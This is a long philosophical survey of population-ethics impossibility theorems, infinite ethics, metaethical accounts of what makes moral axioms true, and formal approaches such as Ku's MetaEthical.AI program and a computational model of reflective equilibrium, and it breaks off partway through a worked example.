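| Theory | First step it rejects | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sider's geometric view | V over W | No anti-egalitarianism |
| Average utilitarianism | W over X | No sadism |
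| Ng's variable value theory | W over X | No sadism |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | W over X | No sadism |
| Maximin | X over Y | Priority |
| Total utilitarianism | Y over Z | No repugnance |

Total utilitarians prefer Z to Y because total welfare is 700,000 in Z and 104,004 in Y. Average utilitarians avoid the repugnant conclusion, but they have to prefer X to W because average welfare is almost 100 in X and about 2 in W. This means they would rather add one person whose life is worse than nothing than add 199,000 people whose lives are worth living.

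Yew-Kwang Ng tried to combine the two views by multiplying average welfare by a factor that grows with the population and eventually levels off. The problem remains even in tiny populations. In an example from Arrhenius that starts with one person with welfare 100, a version of Ng's theory scores adding one person at −1 (about 94) higher than adding two people at 1 (about 92).

Critical-level utilitarians subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from everyone's welfare before adding it up. If the level is 5, a life at 1 counts as −4, so the 199,000 people in W lower the total far more than the one sufferer in X does. Greaves explains that the level is hard to set well. If it is low, a huge population with lives just above it, which may be little better than barely worth living, can still outrank any population of excellent lives. If it is high, the view implies that creating quite good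 lives is bad.

Theodore Sider's formula satisfies Mere Addition and avoids the repugnant conclusion, but only by counting the best-off person's welfare in full and giving less weight to each person below. If each person counts half as much as the next better-off person, two people at 12 and 7 score 15.5, while two people at 10 score only 15. Sider did not recommend the formula and presented it only to show that a theory could meet both conditions. Maximin ranks X below Y because of the one person at −1, and would do so even if X had a trillion people at 100.

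One way to avoid the contradictions is to accept the repugnant conclusion, since Greaves notes that total utilitarianism violates none of the other conditions in any of the theorems. But Arrhenius (2011), in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics*, replaces the condition against repugnance with a weaker one that is harder to reject. Total utilitarians also have to accept that 1,000 people with welfare −100, together with 21 million with welfare 0.01, are better than 1,000 people with welfare 100, because the totals are 110,000 and 100,000. Many people who can accept the repugnant conclusion would find it much harder to accept a thousand lives of torment as well.

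### Infinitely many people

The universe may be infinite, and if so it probably contains infinitely many people. Total welfare is then usually undefined. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, asks how much of a ranking survives if we keep four axioms:

- Pareto: if two worlds contain the same people, and everyone is at least as well off in one as in the other, it is at least as good. If someone is also better off there, it is better.
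- Transitivity: the same axiom as in Harsanyi's theorem, applied to worlds.
- Permutation: for any two worlds, there are two more that are exactly like them except that different people fill the roles, and this holds for every way of reassigning the roles.
- Qualitativeness: if two pairs of worlds differ only in who fills which role, they are ranked in the same way.

Suppose two worlds, Clement and Stormy, both consist of infinitely many islands, each with four inhabitants. In Clement, three people on every island are happy, and in Stormy only one is. Everyone else is miserable, and nobody exists in both worlds. Clement looks better, but under the axioms we can't even say that it is at least as good as Stormy.

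To show this, we pair each inhabitant of Clement with an inhabitant of Stormy. Both worlds have infinitely many happy people, so we can give every happy person in Clement a happy partner and still have infinitely many happy people in Stormy left over. We pair these with miserable people in Clement, and then pair off the remaining miserable people. If all the partners then swap roles, we get Duplicate Clement, which contains Stormy's people, and Duplicate Stormy, which contains Clement's.

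1. Suppose that Clement is at least as good as Stormy. By Qualitativeness, Duplicate Clement is at least as good as Duplicate Stormy.
2. Stormy is better than Duplicate Clement by Pareto. They contain the same people, and the happy ones with miserable partners are happy only in Stormy.
3. Duplicate Stormy is better than Clement by Pareto, because the miserable people with happy partners are now happy.
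4. By transitivity, Stormy is better than Clement, which contradicts the supposition.

A different pairing shows that Stormy is not at least as good as Clement either, so the two worlds are incomparable. Askell shows that most pairs of infinite worlds are also incomparable, and restates the result as an impossibility theorem by adding a fifth claim, that comparable pairs are not incredibly rare.

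None of the five is easy to drop. Without Qualitativeness, the ranking could depend on whether one of the islanders is Barack Obama or someone exactly like him. Permutation is more open to doubt, because some philosophers think Bill Clinton could not have been his own father's father. But this objection rules out only some swaps, and it is hard to see why facts about ancestry should make Clement better. One could also give up Pareto and rank worlds by how densely happiness is spread through space. This favours Clement, but it can also favour a world in which infinitely many people are worse off than in the alternative and nobody is better off.

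Some later work accepts gaps in the ranking and tries to keep them small. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) identifies the most complete ranking that satisfies Pareto, a permutation condition and several other axioms. Risk creates a further problem. *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* (Hong and Russell, 2024) finds that in infinite populations a Pareto principle conflicts with the idea that an option is better if it is sure to turn out better, and that this conflict affects many theories besides utilitarianism.

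### Incomparability and unreliable intuitions

Incomparability could also help with finite populations. If A+ is neither better than A, nor worse, nor equally good, then Mere Addition holds but we can no longer conclude that B is better than A. Arrhenius's 2000 theorem also needs completeness, the assumption that any two populations can be compared. Arrhenius replies that someone who cares only about welfare, and thinks we can compare different people's welfare, has no obvious reason to find a population of excellent lives incomparable with one of dreary lives. Another of his theorems doesn't assume completeness.

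Incomparability also tends to spread to cases that seem easy to compare. Some philosophers hold that we can never compare populations of different sizes. On that view, adding one person is no worse than not adding her, even if her arrival turns everyone else's life from bliss into hell.

A related proposal is that no number of barely good lives can outweigh enough excellent ones. This can satisfy the conditions of several of Arrhenius's theorems if the scale of welfare has a sharp break somewhere, which those theorems assume it doesn't. However, versions of the theorems for risky choices do not need that assumption.

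Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer think our intuition against the repugnant conclusion is mistaken, and they attribute it to bias. This is plausible, since nobody can picture a trillion lives. But the other conditions in the theorem also concern huge numbers of people, so anyone who makes this argument should explain why our intuitions about those conditions are more trustworthy.

### What 29 researchers agreed on

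*What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) argues that a theory of population can be minimally adequate without avoiding the repugnant conclusion. Its 29 authors include Tännsjö, Greaves, Broome and Ng. One of them, Spears, explains in *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for population ethics* (2021) that they agreed for different reasons. Some think the conclusion is true, some are unsure but don't think it would matter much, and others think it makes no sense. The group wants the field to stop treating avoiding the conclusion as the central goal, partly because governments have to make decisions that affect future populations.

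Some readers of Spears agreed with every claim in the paper and still disliked it. One complained that it offers little argument and pressures others to conform, and that nobody had surveyed the people who disagree. Another reader defended it, saying that philosophers had made the main arguments decades ago and the field had continued as before.

Because of the signatures, the condition against repugnance now fails Sidgwick's fourth test, under which an axiom loses its standing if competent judges deny it. The signatures are not evidence that the repugnant conclusion is true, particularly as some of the signatories don't believe it.

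Another argument is that requiring theories to avoid the repugnant conclusion never separated good ones from bad ones. Suppose a million people already exist at welfare −10. Adding 1,000 people at 100 raises the average to about −9.9, while adding a million people at 0.01 raises it to about −5. Average utilitarianism, which was thought to avoid the repugnant conclusion, therefore favors adding the million barely good lives. If we count such cases as instances of the repugnant conclusion, every plausible ranking provably implies some instance of it.

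### From contradiction to error theory

*A New Argument for Moral Error Theory* reaches a far more drastic conclusion, that no moral judgments are true. The argument starts from the sixth of Arrhenius's theorems, which uses weaker conditions than the theorem above, and assumes that each condition is extremely hard to deny. The conditions cannot all be true together, so at least one is false. The difficult step is showing that if one moral claim is false, they all are.

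The paper considers three ways to do this and rejects two. One compares the conditions to "1 + 1 = 2". If that turned out to be false, we might lose confidence in all our arithmetic, but this would show only that we lack knowledge, not that there are no truths. The other treats the conditions as the basic principles that explain the rest of morality. But they seem too specific for that, and even if they were basic, we could revise them.

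The paper instead suggests that if anything is good, the conditions are true by virtue of the concept of goodness. Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau hold that some substantive moral claims are conceptual truths, for example that it is wrong, other things being equal, to humiliate people just for pleasure. They hoped this would support moral realism. But if Arrhenius's conditions have the same status, the concept of goodness is contradictory, so nothing is good, just as nothing is a round square.

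This argument is ingenious, but it works only if all the conditions are conceptual truths, which is hard to believe. Dominance is a good candidate, but Priority isn't, because a supporter of maximin who rejects Priority seems to understand perfectly well what "better" means. The paper allows that people can have a concept and fail to see what follows from it, perhaps because they are influenced by a bad theory. That is possible, but then we need some other reason to think that maximin's supporters misunderstand the concept of goodness, rather than understanding it and being either right or wrong about what is better.

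A subject can survive the discovery that one of its concepts is contradictory. Mathematicians once assumed that every condition determines a set. Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from this in 1901, and mathematicians changed the axioms and kept studying sets. If our concept of goodness turned out to be inconsistent, we could try to replace it with a similar, consistent one, although people might disagree about which replacement to use.

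The contradictions also arise if morality is about right action rather than which populations are better. Greaves points out that Arrhenius has proved parallel theorems about what we ought to choose.

### Asking Claude for new proofs

Impossibility proofs in ethics are usually short, and most of the work is finding conditions whose conflict is informative. One writer on an online forum thought AI might be good at this and asked Anthropic's model Claude for new proofs in three sessions. The proofs passed a quick check, but the writer did not verify them carefully.

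| Claude's result | The writer's verdict |
|---|---|
| Being uncertain between moral theories does not get around Arrhenius's theorem | Somewhat interesting, but intuitively obvious |
| A theory that values both total welfare and relief of the most serious complaints is either intransitive or reducible to a single scale | Uninteresting, because the definition of relieving complaints does all the work |
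| Five reasonable axioms for an aligned AI agent are inconsistent | Uninteresting, because it is a trivial special case of Sen's liberal paradox |

A commenter was harsher and called the proofs pretty bad. Arrhenius's theorem applies to every complete and transitive ranking of populations, so it obviously still applies when the ranking comes from weighing several theories. In proving this, Claude introduced an axiom about agreement, never used it, and went back and forth about whether it mattered. Another axiom applied to populations that differ by no more than some fixed amount, which is true of any two populations. The commenter had found language models surprisingly weak at formal philosophy, and guessed that they learn from far more bad philosophical reasoning than bad mathematics.

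Three quick sessions provide little evidence about what AI can do, and the commenter suspected that the model had not been given extra time to reason. But the complaints are instructive because a proof assistant, which checks only validity, would not have detected most of the problems they describe.

The writer expects AI to be better at finding such proofs than at telling us how to respond to them. In 1991 Sider could still suggest that a satisfactory theory of population was perhaps "just around the bend", but Arrhenius's proof now forces anyone who accepts its background assumptions to give up at least one of the six conditions. A total utilitarian, a critical-level utilitarian and a supporter of maximin can all agree that the proof is correct and still give up different conditions. To decide between them, we have to judge whether it is worse to accept the repugnant conclusion, to prefer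 adding a miserable life to adding many that are worth living, or to let one slightly bad life outweigh a trillion excellent ones.

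## What would make moral axioms true

People who respond differently to Arrhenius's proof usually think the others have made a mistake. A false claim about the boiling point of water misdescribes water, but philosophers disagree about what, if anything, a false moral axiom misdescribes.

Suppose Nora has promised to help Omar move house, and then a friend offers her a ticket to a concert that day. She would enjoy the concert slightly more than Omar would mind carrying his boxes alone, so breaking her promise would slightly increase total welfare. A formal model contains the axiom "It is wrong to break a promise for a small gain." Metaethicists have given at least seven accounts of when this axiom is true, and so of what it would mean to call the model correct.

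| Position | When the axiom is true | What "this model is correct" means |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | Such acts have a certain natural property, whatever anyone thinks of them | The model identifies the acts with that property |
| Non-naturalist realism | Such acts are wrong, and this is a further fact that is neither natural nor supernatural | The model matches these further facts |
| Constructivism | A suitable procedure for settling what to do leads to a rule against such acts | The procedure leads to the model's axioms |
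| Ideal-observer theory | A fully informed and impartial observer would disapprove of such acts | The model gives the observer's verdicts |
| Relativism | The standards of a particular community forbid such acts | The model matches that community's standards |
| Expressivism | To call it true is to express disapproval of such acts | To call it correct is to endorse its verdicts |
| Error theory | Never | No model that calls any act wrong is correct |

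### Realism about right and wrong

Realists hold that moral facts do not depend on anyone's beliefs or attitudes. Naturalists add that they are natural facts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) tentatively describes as facts that scientific methods can tell us about. In David Copp's version, to be good is to promote social cooperation. If Copp is right, researchers could gather evidence for an axiom against breaking promises for small gains by testing whether groups cooperate less when their members do so. But no measurement of cooperation can show that goodness consists in promoting it, so that bridge principle needs separate support.

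Frank Jackson argues that wrongness must be a natural property. Two acts with all the same natural features can't differ in whether they are wrong. So we can imagine listing the natural features of every possible wrong act and joining the items with "or". The result is one very long natural property that all and only wrong acts have. If properties that necessarily go together are the same property, then wrongness is this long one. Critics reply that having three angles and having three sides seem to be different properties, even though every triangle has both. Even if the argument works, it doesn't determine which acts the list describes, so someone who thinks Nora may go to the concert can accept every step and leave her act out.

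Other naturalists think that nobody could write the list down. They compare goodness to health, which is a natural property even though healthy bodies have no single look or chemical composition. If goodness is like this, naturalism could be true even though no formula in non-moral terms could capture goodness. That would be a problem for anyone who hopes to write ethics as an objective function.

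Non-naturalists think the search for a natural property is misguided. According to *Moral Non-Naturalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold, very roughly, that moral philosophy is autonomous from the natural sciences. David Enoch says natural and normative properties are too different to be identical. On this view, the evidence for an axiom would come from careful reflection, much as it does for the axioms of set theory. But it is hard to see how anyone could check that such reflection leads to the moral facts, especially since evolution may have shaped our intuitions for reasons unrelated to their truth. Two careful people with opposite intuitions about Nora would have no further test to settle their disagreement.

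### Truth that depends on people

Constructivism suits formal methods best, because we can often prove what a procedure leads to. Harsanyi did this for an observer with an equal chance of becoming anyone. The difficulty is choosing the procedure. Rawls used a different veil of ignorance and reached a different rule, and both derivations could be flawless. If constructivists defend their choice on moral grounds, such as fairness, they need a moral truth that the procedure did not produce. If they defend it by appealing to what every agent must accept, they face the objections to Gewirth.

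Ideal-observer theorists replace the procedure with a person. Peter Railton uses a similar device to explain what is good for someone. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels terrible but doesn't know he is dehydrated. A fully informed version of him, Lonnie-Plus, would advise him to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him. The example works because Lonnie-Plus needs only a few useful facts that Lonnie lacks. A person who knew everything might become suicidally depressed or go mad, and we cannot create one to find out.

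Another question is whether an impartial observer's disapproval makes an act wrong or is a response to its wrongness. Railton thinks Lonnie-Plus recommends fluids because they are good for Lonnie, not the other way round. If an impartial observer likewise disapproves of Nora's plan because it is wrong, the disapproval is a sign of wrongness, and something else must make the plan wrong.

Relativism is the easiest view to test, since anthropologists can find out what a community condemns. But people sometimes condemn by mistake. If Omar's friends are angry because they think Nora was at a concert when she was in hospital, their anger doesn't show that she broke one of their norms. *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom 2022), a set of draft notes, therefore identifies a society's moral norms with the rules that would describe its reactions if they were "slightly idealized". The idealisation is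 slight because, in practice, Nora can tell her accusers about the hospital but can't make them reflect for a million years.

Bostrom adds that moral realism may be true "on some definitions, though not on others" if there are definite facts about these idealised reactions. On this account, a person who thinks that her whole community is wrong can be right if the others would agree with her after a few corrections. If they would still reject her view, she is wrong by her community's norms, though Bostrom speculates that she might be right by the norms of some larger community, perhaps one that includes other civilisations or superintelligences. But most dissenters mean that a practice is wrong regardless of who approves of it.

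### Doing without moral facts

Expressivists are non-cognitivists who think that moral claims express attitudes such as disapproval. Psychologists could support this theory by showing that people who sincerely call an act wrong are nearly always motivated to avoid it, but that would be evidence about moral language rather than the axiom. If expressivists are right, we can check only whether someone's attitudes are consistent with each other.

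People can accept the premise "If it is wrong to break a promise for a small gain, it is wrong to talk someone else into breaking one" without disapproving of either act. Yet together with the axiom, it is supposed to imply that it is wrong for the friend to talk Nora into coming. Peter Geach pointed out that if "wrong" expresses disapproval in the axiom but not after "if", the word seems to change meaning partway through the argument. Expressivists such as Allan Gibbard reply that someone who accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion has attitudes that conflict. Moral proofs could then show people where their attitudes conflict, but expressivists would still have to explain why those attitudes conflict, and philosophers disagree about whether expressivists can do this.

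Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims are attempts to describe facts, but think they all fail. Richard Joyce argues that the idea of morality includes the claim that everyone has reason to do what is right, whatever they want. If there are only natural facts, and they do not give everyone such reasons, then nothing is wrong. Railton would rather revise the idea to require only that people *typically* have reason to act morally. Studying how people use the word "wrong" could show whether they would accept this revision, but no observation could show directly that the reasons Joyce describes don't exist.

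Error theory, the view that all moral claims are false, also conflicts with standard deontic logic. In this logic, "permitted" means "not forbidden", so if the claim that Nora's act is forbidden is false, the moral claim that it is permitted must be true. Anyone who builds a model in this logic has therefore ruled out error theory before adding any moral axioms.

It is unclear how much any of this matters to Nora. Väyrynen (2019) observes that most expressivists and error theorists regard their theories as independent of moral questions like hers. Quietists go further, holding that only ethically relevant considerations bear on which ethical views to accept (Sepielli, *Quietism and Counter-Normativity*). On this view, Omar's sore back is relevant to whether Nora should keep her promise, but the metaphysics of wrongness generally isn't. A quietist could call a model correct on moral grounds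 alone, but then there is no way to check it from outside morality.

### Moore's open question argument

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore attacked the idea that we could establish a moral axiom by defining a moral word. With "pleasant" as the example, the usual modern version of the argument is:

1. If "good" meant "pleasant", anyone who understood both words would know that whatever is pleasant is good, just as anyone who understands "bachelor" knows that bachelors are unmarried.
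2. But a person can understand both words and still wonder whether something pleasant, such as a sadist's enjoyment, is good.
3. So "good" does not mean "pleasant".
4. The same is true of every other term for a natural property.
5. So goodness is not a natural property.

Premise 1 assumes that correct definitions are obvious, but they often aren't. Mathematicians worked with continuous functions for a long time before anyone defined "continuous" precisely. William Frankena objected to premise 2 in 1939 because someone who sincerely believes that "good" means "pleasant" will not find the question open. Step 4 generalises from a handful of failed definitions, but if "good" has exactly one correct definition, we should expect all the other candidates to fail.

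The most influential reply to Moore's argument concerns its last step. People in 1700 understood the word "water", but they could not have known that water is H₂O just by thinking about the word. "Water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning but refer to the same substance, as chemists later discovered. Similarly, "good" could differ in meaning from every natural term and still refer to a natural property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most metaethicists now think Moore's argument has no force against this kind of naturalism, although most also think it succeeds against definitions of "good".

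So if the doctor turns Maximising into a definition of "right", Moore's argument suggests that her definition differs from the word's ordinary meaning, but it does not show that maximising welfare is wrong.

Part of the open question argument may survive. McPherson (2015), in *Open question argument*, notes that its most influential defenders now connect it to the role of ethical concepts in deliberation. Nora can know that breaking her promise would slightly increase total welfare and still have to decide whether to break it, whereas knowing that a glass contains H₂O settles whether it contains water.

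### Moral Twin Earth

Chemists could discover what water is because they had samples of it. Cornell realists hoped to study moral properties in a similar way. One of them, Richard Boyd, proposed that a word refers to whatever property causally regulates its use in such a way that people's beliefs about the property tend to become more accurate over time. On this view, we would find out what "right" refers to by investigating what regulates our use of the word.

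Hilary Putnam had defended a theory like this for "water" with a thought experiment. On Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water, but it is a different chemical, XYZ. A Twin Earther who points to it and says "this is water" is right, because her word refers to XYZ. She also doesn't disagree with a visitor from Earth who says that XYZ isn't water, because they use "water" to refer to different things.

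In 1991 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons tried the same experiment with moral words. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) gives a simple version with two societies that both use "right" and "wrong" to praise and blame. The property of maximising happiness regulates these words in the first society, and the property of conforming to Kant's categorical imperative regulates them in the second. If Nora's plan maximises happiness but violates the imperative, the first society says that she does nothing wrong, and the second says that she does.

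On Boyd's theory, both societies speak the truth. In the terms of *Moral Kombat*, one asserts P while the other denies Q, so their disagreement is merely apparent. But they do seem to disagree. One would tell Nora to go to the concert and the other would tell her to help Omar, and explaining what each society means by its moral words would not settle the matter. Horgan and Timmons conclude that moral words do not refer to whatever regulates their use.

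Janice Dowell replies that our hunches about whether we would disagree with an imaginary society are not evidence about what our own words mean. That is a fair point about languages nobody speaks, but a similar problem arises within a single society. Someone can say, "This is the kind of act that regulates our use of 'wrong', but it shouldn't, because there is nothing wrong with it." Boyd's theory implies that this speaker contradicts herself, but she doesn't seem to.

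*Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* favours an Aristotelian reply that builds on Geach's account of the word "good". Geach argued that "good" works like "large". A large mouse is still a small animal, and a good tennis player may be a bad father, so we always have to ask, "A good *what*?" If the standard for a good human being depends on what human beings are, then it applies equally to the people in both societies, and at least one society has misjudged Nora. But humans also characteristically fight ideological wars and care mostly about their friends and families. Aristotelians usually answer that a good human life is guided by reason, but then we need to know what good reasoning recommends about the concert.

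### Communities with different normative concepts

Perhaps the defenders of Boyd's theory are right and the two societies are talking about different things. Matti Eklund considers what would follow in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). Imagine a community whose word "ought\*" has the same role as our "ought". When people there conclude that they ought\* to do something, they do it, and they blame those who don't. But the word applies to different acts, so we can truly say that Nora ought to keep her promise while they truly say that she ought\* to break it.

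Neither community has made a factual mistake. We could truly say that they *ought* to use our concept, and they could truly reply that we *ought\** to use theirs. It is hard even to ask which concept is better without using one of them.

Some realists think that reality itself favours one way of acting, a view that Eklund calls ardent realism. They cannot be content with two sets of truths, each of which guides the people who believe it. They could argue that a concept's role in guiding action determines what it refers to. Two concepts with exactly the same role would then always apply to the same acts, and Eklund's community could not exist. This would rescue ardent realism, but it is not obvious what argument would show that a concept's role in guiding action makes it refer to a particular property.

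On Bostrom's more relaxed view, if the communities live far apart, we can treat "ought\*" as a foreign concept that interests only our anthropologists. If they meet every day, it is more convenient to say that they disagree and that at most one of them is right. This is sensible advice about how to talk, but it makes whether they morally disagree depend partly on convenience, and an ardent realist denies that it does.

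One team could verify a perfect formal theory of "ought" while another verified a perfect formal theory of "ought\*". An AI or a person with both would still need to choose which to act on.

### A metaethical theory as a program

June Ku has tried to make one metaethical view precise enough to compute. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (Ku, 2019) introduces MetaEthical.AI, a program meant to specify the goals that an AI should have, written in setlX, a programming language based on set theory. The program assumes unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it, so nobody can run it on real people. Ku hopes that it turns the philosophical problems into engineering ones.

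For Nora, it would work roughly as follows:

1. It finds the decision algorithm that her brain implements, which describes her in terms of beliefs, preferences and choices instead of neurons. There must be a translation from brain states to states of the algorithm that gives the same result whether one runs the brain and then translates, or translates and then runs the algorithm. Many algorithms might pass, so the program prefers those that compress her brain's behaviour well and make her beliefs coherent and her choices rational.
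2. It determines what her thoughts refer to. The simplest ones refer to her own sensations. Others are logical and causal combinations of these, such as "the cause of this sensation", and a long enough combination could refer to Omar.
3. It derives the values that she would hold by her own higher-order standards, which are standards for what to value or how to decide. Perhaps she wants to go to the concert but also thinks that she shouldn't give in to whatever is most tempting. The program simulates every way in which she might develop and combines the resulting values. A version of her counts for more if it meets her standards better, stays closer to who she is, and is more likely.
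4. It restates everyone's values in terms of events in the world, and a social welfare function finds a compromise between them.

Ku estimated that about 42% of the program's procedures had automated tests. The tests generally covered the easier procedures and simpler cases, because code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on an ordinary one. Ku expected the remaining bugs to be fairly minor.

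A reader of Ku's *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* found a more serious problem in the last stage. The social welfare function ranked outcomes from best to worst but did not assign them numbers. Such a ranking does not determine whether a middling outcome is better than a 50% chance of the best and a 50% chance of the worst, and an AI would face choices like this constantly. Ku agreed, and planned to rank lotteries over outcomes instead of the outcomes themselves. That would be an improvement, but someone would still have to decide how to compare one person's utilities with another's.

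The reader also noticed that the compromise depends on how the AI divides the world into outcomes. For example, a simple rule might select the outcome with the best average rank. Five people rank A first, B second and C third, while two rank B first, C second and A third. A wins with an average rank of 1.57, against 1.71 for B. But if the AI counts C as two outcomes because it could happen in two ways, A drops to fourth for two people, its average becomes 1.86, and B wins, even though nobody cares which way C happens. Ku replied that the first version takes the list of outcomes as given.

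Suppose Ku fixes all of this, tests every procedure and proves that the code meets its specification. We would then know that the program computes what people would value by their own higher-order standards, and how it combines the results, but not whether those values are right. If Nora's standards, followed through perfectly, approve of breaking promises for small gains, the program should report this when given her brain as input. A non-naturalist could accept the output as accurate and still think Nora is wrong about promises. An error theorist could accept it as a fact about Nora's brain. Ku mostly rejects norms that are universal to all agents and expects people's norms to overlap because of their shared evolutionary history, but tests of the code are not evidence for this.

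Some of the program's inputs are also moral choices. It uses only adult human brains, so children and animals count only as much as adults would care about them. This is a controversial way to decide whose interests matter, even though parents may care a great deal about their children.

Ku is aware that the theory might be wrong, and suggests checking whether it matches our concept of "ought". This would be a new kind of test for a moral model. We would work out what the word "right" refers to and check whether the model got it correct, instead of asking whether a verdict seems right.

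### Whether a theory of reference can justify a moral conclusion

The shortest argument from a theory of reference to a moral conclusion uses Boyd's theory:

1. "Right" refers to the property that causally regulates our use of the word.
2. The property of maximising the satisfaction of people's desires regulates our use of "right".
3. So "right" refers to maximising the satisfaction of people's desires.
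4. So an act is right if and only if it maximises the satisfaction of people's desires.

The last step needs only some uncontroversial assumptions about truth. If the premises are true, Nora wants to go to the concert more than Omar wants her help, and nobody else's desires are affected, then she ought to go. In *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology*, Hambly and Yeo (2025) argue that we cannot learn moral truths in this way even if we have good reason to believe the premises.

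Their first reason is that the argument skips a check people normally make. People are strongly disposed not to accept that a property matters morally until they have considered whether it does, for example by thinking about cases like Nora's. A theory of what moral words refer to should respect how people use them, including this habit, so the evidence for the theory also gives us a reason to distrust an argument that skips the check.

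Hambly and Yeo illustrate the second with an example from a zoo. The animals in a pen look like zebras, so we conclude that they are zebras, and therefore not mules painted to look like zebras. But painted mules would look the same, so the animals' appearance is no evidence against that possibility. We could trust their appearance only if we already had reason to rule out such a trick. Philosophers often support a theory of reference by showing that it makes familiar moral judgments true, such as that giving to charity is right. Because this argument assumes those judgments, it can't also support them.

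The third reason is that the argument doesn't need the theory of reference. Seeing a player kick a ball between two posts is evidence that she scored and also that a football match is taking place. If the referee disallows the goal, we still have just as much evidence of the match. Similarly, if our moral judgments support the conclusion about desires, they support it directly, whether or not Boyd is right about reference.

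The second and third reasons apply only to philosophers who use moral judgments to support their theory. A philosopher could try to support the theory with other words, such as "water" and "Madagascar", and then apply it to "right". Hambly and Yeo acknowledge in a note that their zebra argument might not cover a theory supported in a different way. But Moral Twin Earth is a reason to doubt that "right" works like "water", and that doubt is hard to answer without going back to moral cases.

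Other theories of reference supply the missing check. Preston Werner proposes that "right" refers to whatever property our best methods of moral justification converge on. These methods might include intuition or reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our principles and judgments to fit each other. His theory avoids the first two problems. But if we knew that those methods converged on keeping promises, we would already have a good reason to keep our promises, and the theory would add nothing.

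Hambly and Yeo agree that if an infallible oracle told us which theory of reference is true, we could use the argument, but only because the oracle must have checked which properties matter morally. This doesn't seem to follow, since an oracle that knew everything about language might know what "right" refers to without having thought about morality at all. But nobody has such an oracle, so philosophers have to defend their theories of reference with evidence.

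One might object that we can't tell whether our moral judgments are reliable until we have a theory of reference that tells us what they are about. Laura and François Schroeter compare judging their reliability without one to watching someone throw darts without knowing which of two targets she is aiming at. Hambly and Yeo answer that if most of her darts land where the targets overlap, we can tell that she throws well. Similarly, rival theories of reference are all likely to imply that it is right to help someone when you lose nothing by it. We therefore have some reason to trust methods of moral thinking that get such cases right, even before we settle what "right" refers to. We have less reason to trust them about Nora, because the right answer in her case if "right" refers to maximising happiness is the opposite of the right answer if it refers to obeying the categorical imperative.

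## Testing axioms against moral judgments and expert agreement

If a theory of reference can't show that a moral axiom is true, the axiom's supporters have to defend it some other way. Some philosophers hold that an axiom can be self-evident, so that anyone who understands it and thinks carefully can see that it is true. Sidgwick defended the principle of universal good this way, though he also required that competent judges not deny it. Others argue that an axiom gains support by fitting our judgments about particular cases, other principles and the world.

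If every belief needs support from another belief, nobody ever finishes justifying anything. Treating some axioms as self-evident stops this regress, but it gives two people who find opposite axioms evident no way to settle their disagreement. Most moral philosophers now look for fit between axioms and moral judgments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this search as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

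### Adjusting principles and judgments to each other

Nelson Goodman described the method in 1955 as a way of justifying logic. We support a rule of inference by pointing to inferences we accept, and an inference by pointing to a rule. Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought it harmless. We change a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. John Rawls brought the idea into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named its goal "reflective equilibrium". He started from considered judgments, the ones we make when we are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain.

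Suppose the doctor accepts Maximising but is also sure that the surgeon in Transplant must not kill the healthy patient. She can't keep both views, and she is more confident about the surgeon, so she adds an exception to her principle that forbids killing anyone. Then she considers the runaway trolley and judges that a bystander may divert it, although this kills one person to save five. Her new principle forbids that, so she narrows the exception to killing someone *as a means*. The principle now fits both judgments, because the surgeon needs the patient's death to get the organs, whereas the bystander would still save the five if the person on the side track jumped clear.

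If she stops here, she has made her original views more coherent, which is called narrow reflective equilibrium. To reach wide equilibrium, she also has to consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theories from outside ethics. One such theory tries to explain why most people object to pushing a large man off a footbridge when that is the only way to stop the trolley. Brain scans show more activity in areas associated with emotion when people think about such cases, and Peter Singer attributes this to evolution. Our ancestors could kill someone by pushing him for millions of years, but nobody could divert a trolley until recently. Singer thinks the age of a method of killing doesn't matter morally. If the doctor agrees, she may stop trusting her reaction to the footbridge case, and perhaps to the surgeon case as well, and go back to Maximising.

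Norman Daniels added the requirement that such outside theories have independent support. If the doctor's only reason to think the difference between means and side effects matters is that it yields her verdicts about the surgeon and the trolley, citing it gives those verdicts no further support.

### Equilibrium by computer

This description leaves a lot open, such as how much a simple principle is worth compared with a firm judgment. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a program. They start with a fixed pool of sentences and a list of which sentences imply which. An agent's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and these may conflict, as long as she never accepts both a sentence and its direct negation. Her theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same pool. The program scores the combination on three quantities:

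| Quantity | When it is high | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The theory implies the commitments and nothing else | 0.35 |
| Systematicity | A few principles have many implications | 0.55 |
| Faithfulness | The agent keeps the commitments she started with | 0.10 |

The program first finds the theory with the best overall score given the commitments, then the commitments with the best score given the theory, and repeats until nothing changes.

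Their main example has seven sentences with no particular content, but we can supply some. Two are rival principles. One is Maximising, and the other, Duties, is that we owe it to each person not to kill them, to keep our promises to them, and to help them if it costs us nothing. The other five are verdicts:

| Verdict | Duties | Maximising |
|---|---|---|
| Omar has a complaint if Nora breaks her promise | Implies it | Silent |
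| The surgeon must not kill the healthy patient | Implies it | Denies it |
| We should help someone in need if it costs nothing | Implies it | Implies it |
| Nora may break her promise for a small gain | Denies it | Implies it |
| The doctor should concentrate the medicine | Silent | Implies it |

Suppose an agent starts with Maximising and the first three verdicts, which is an inconsistent set.

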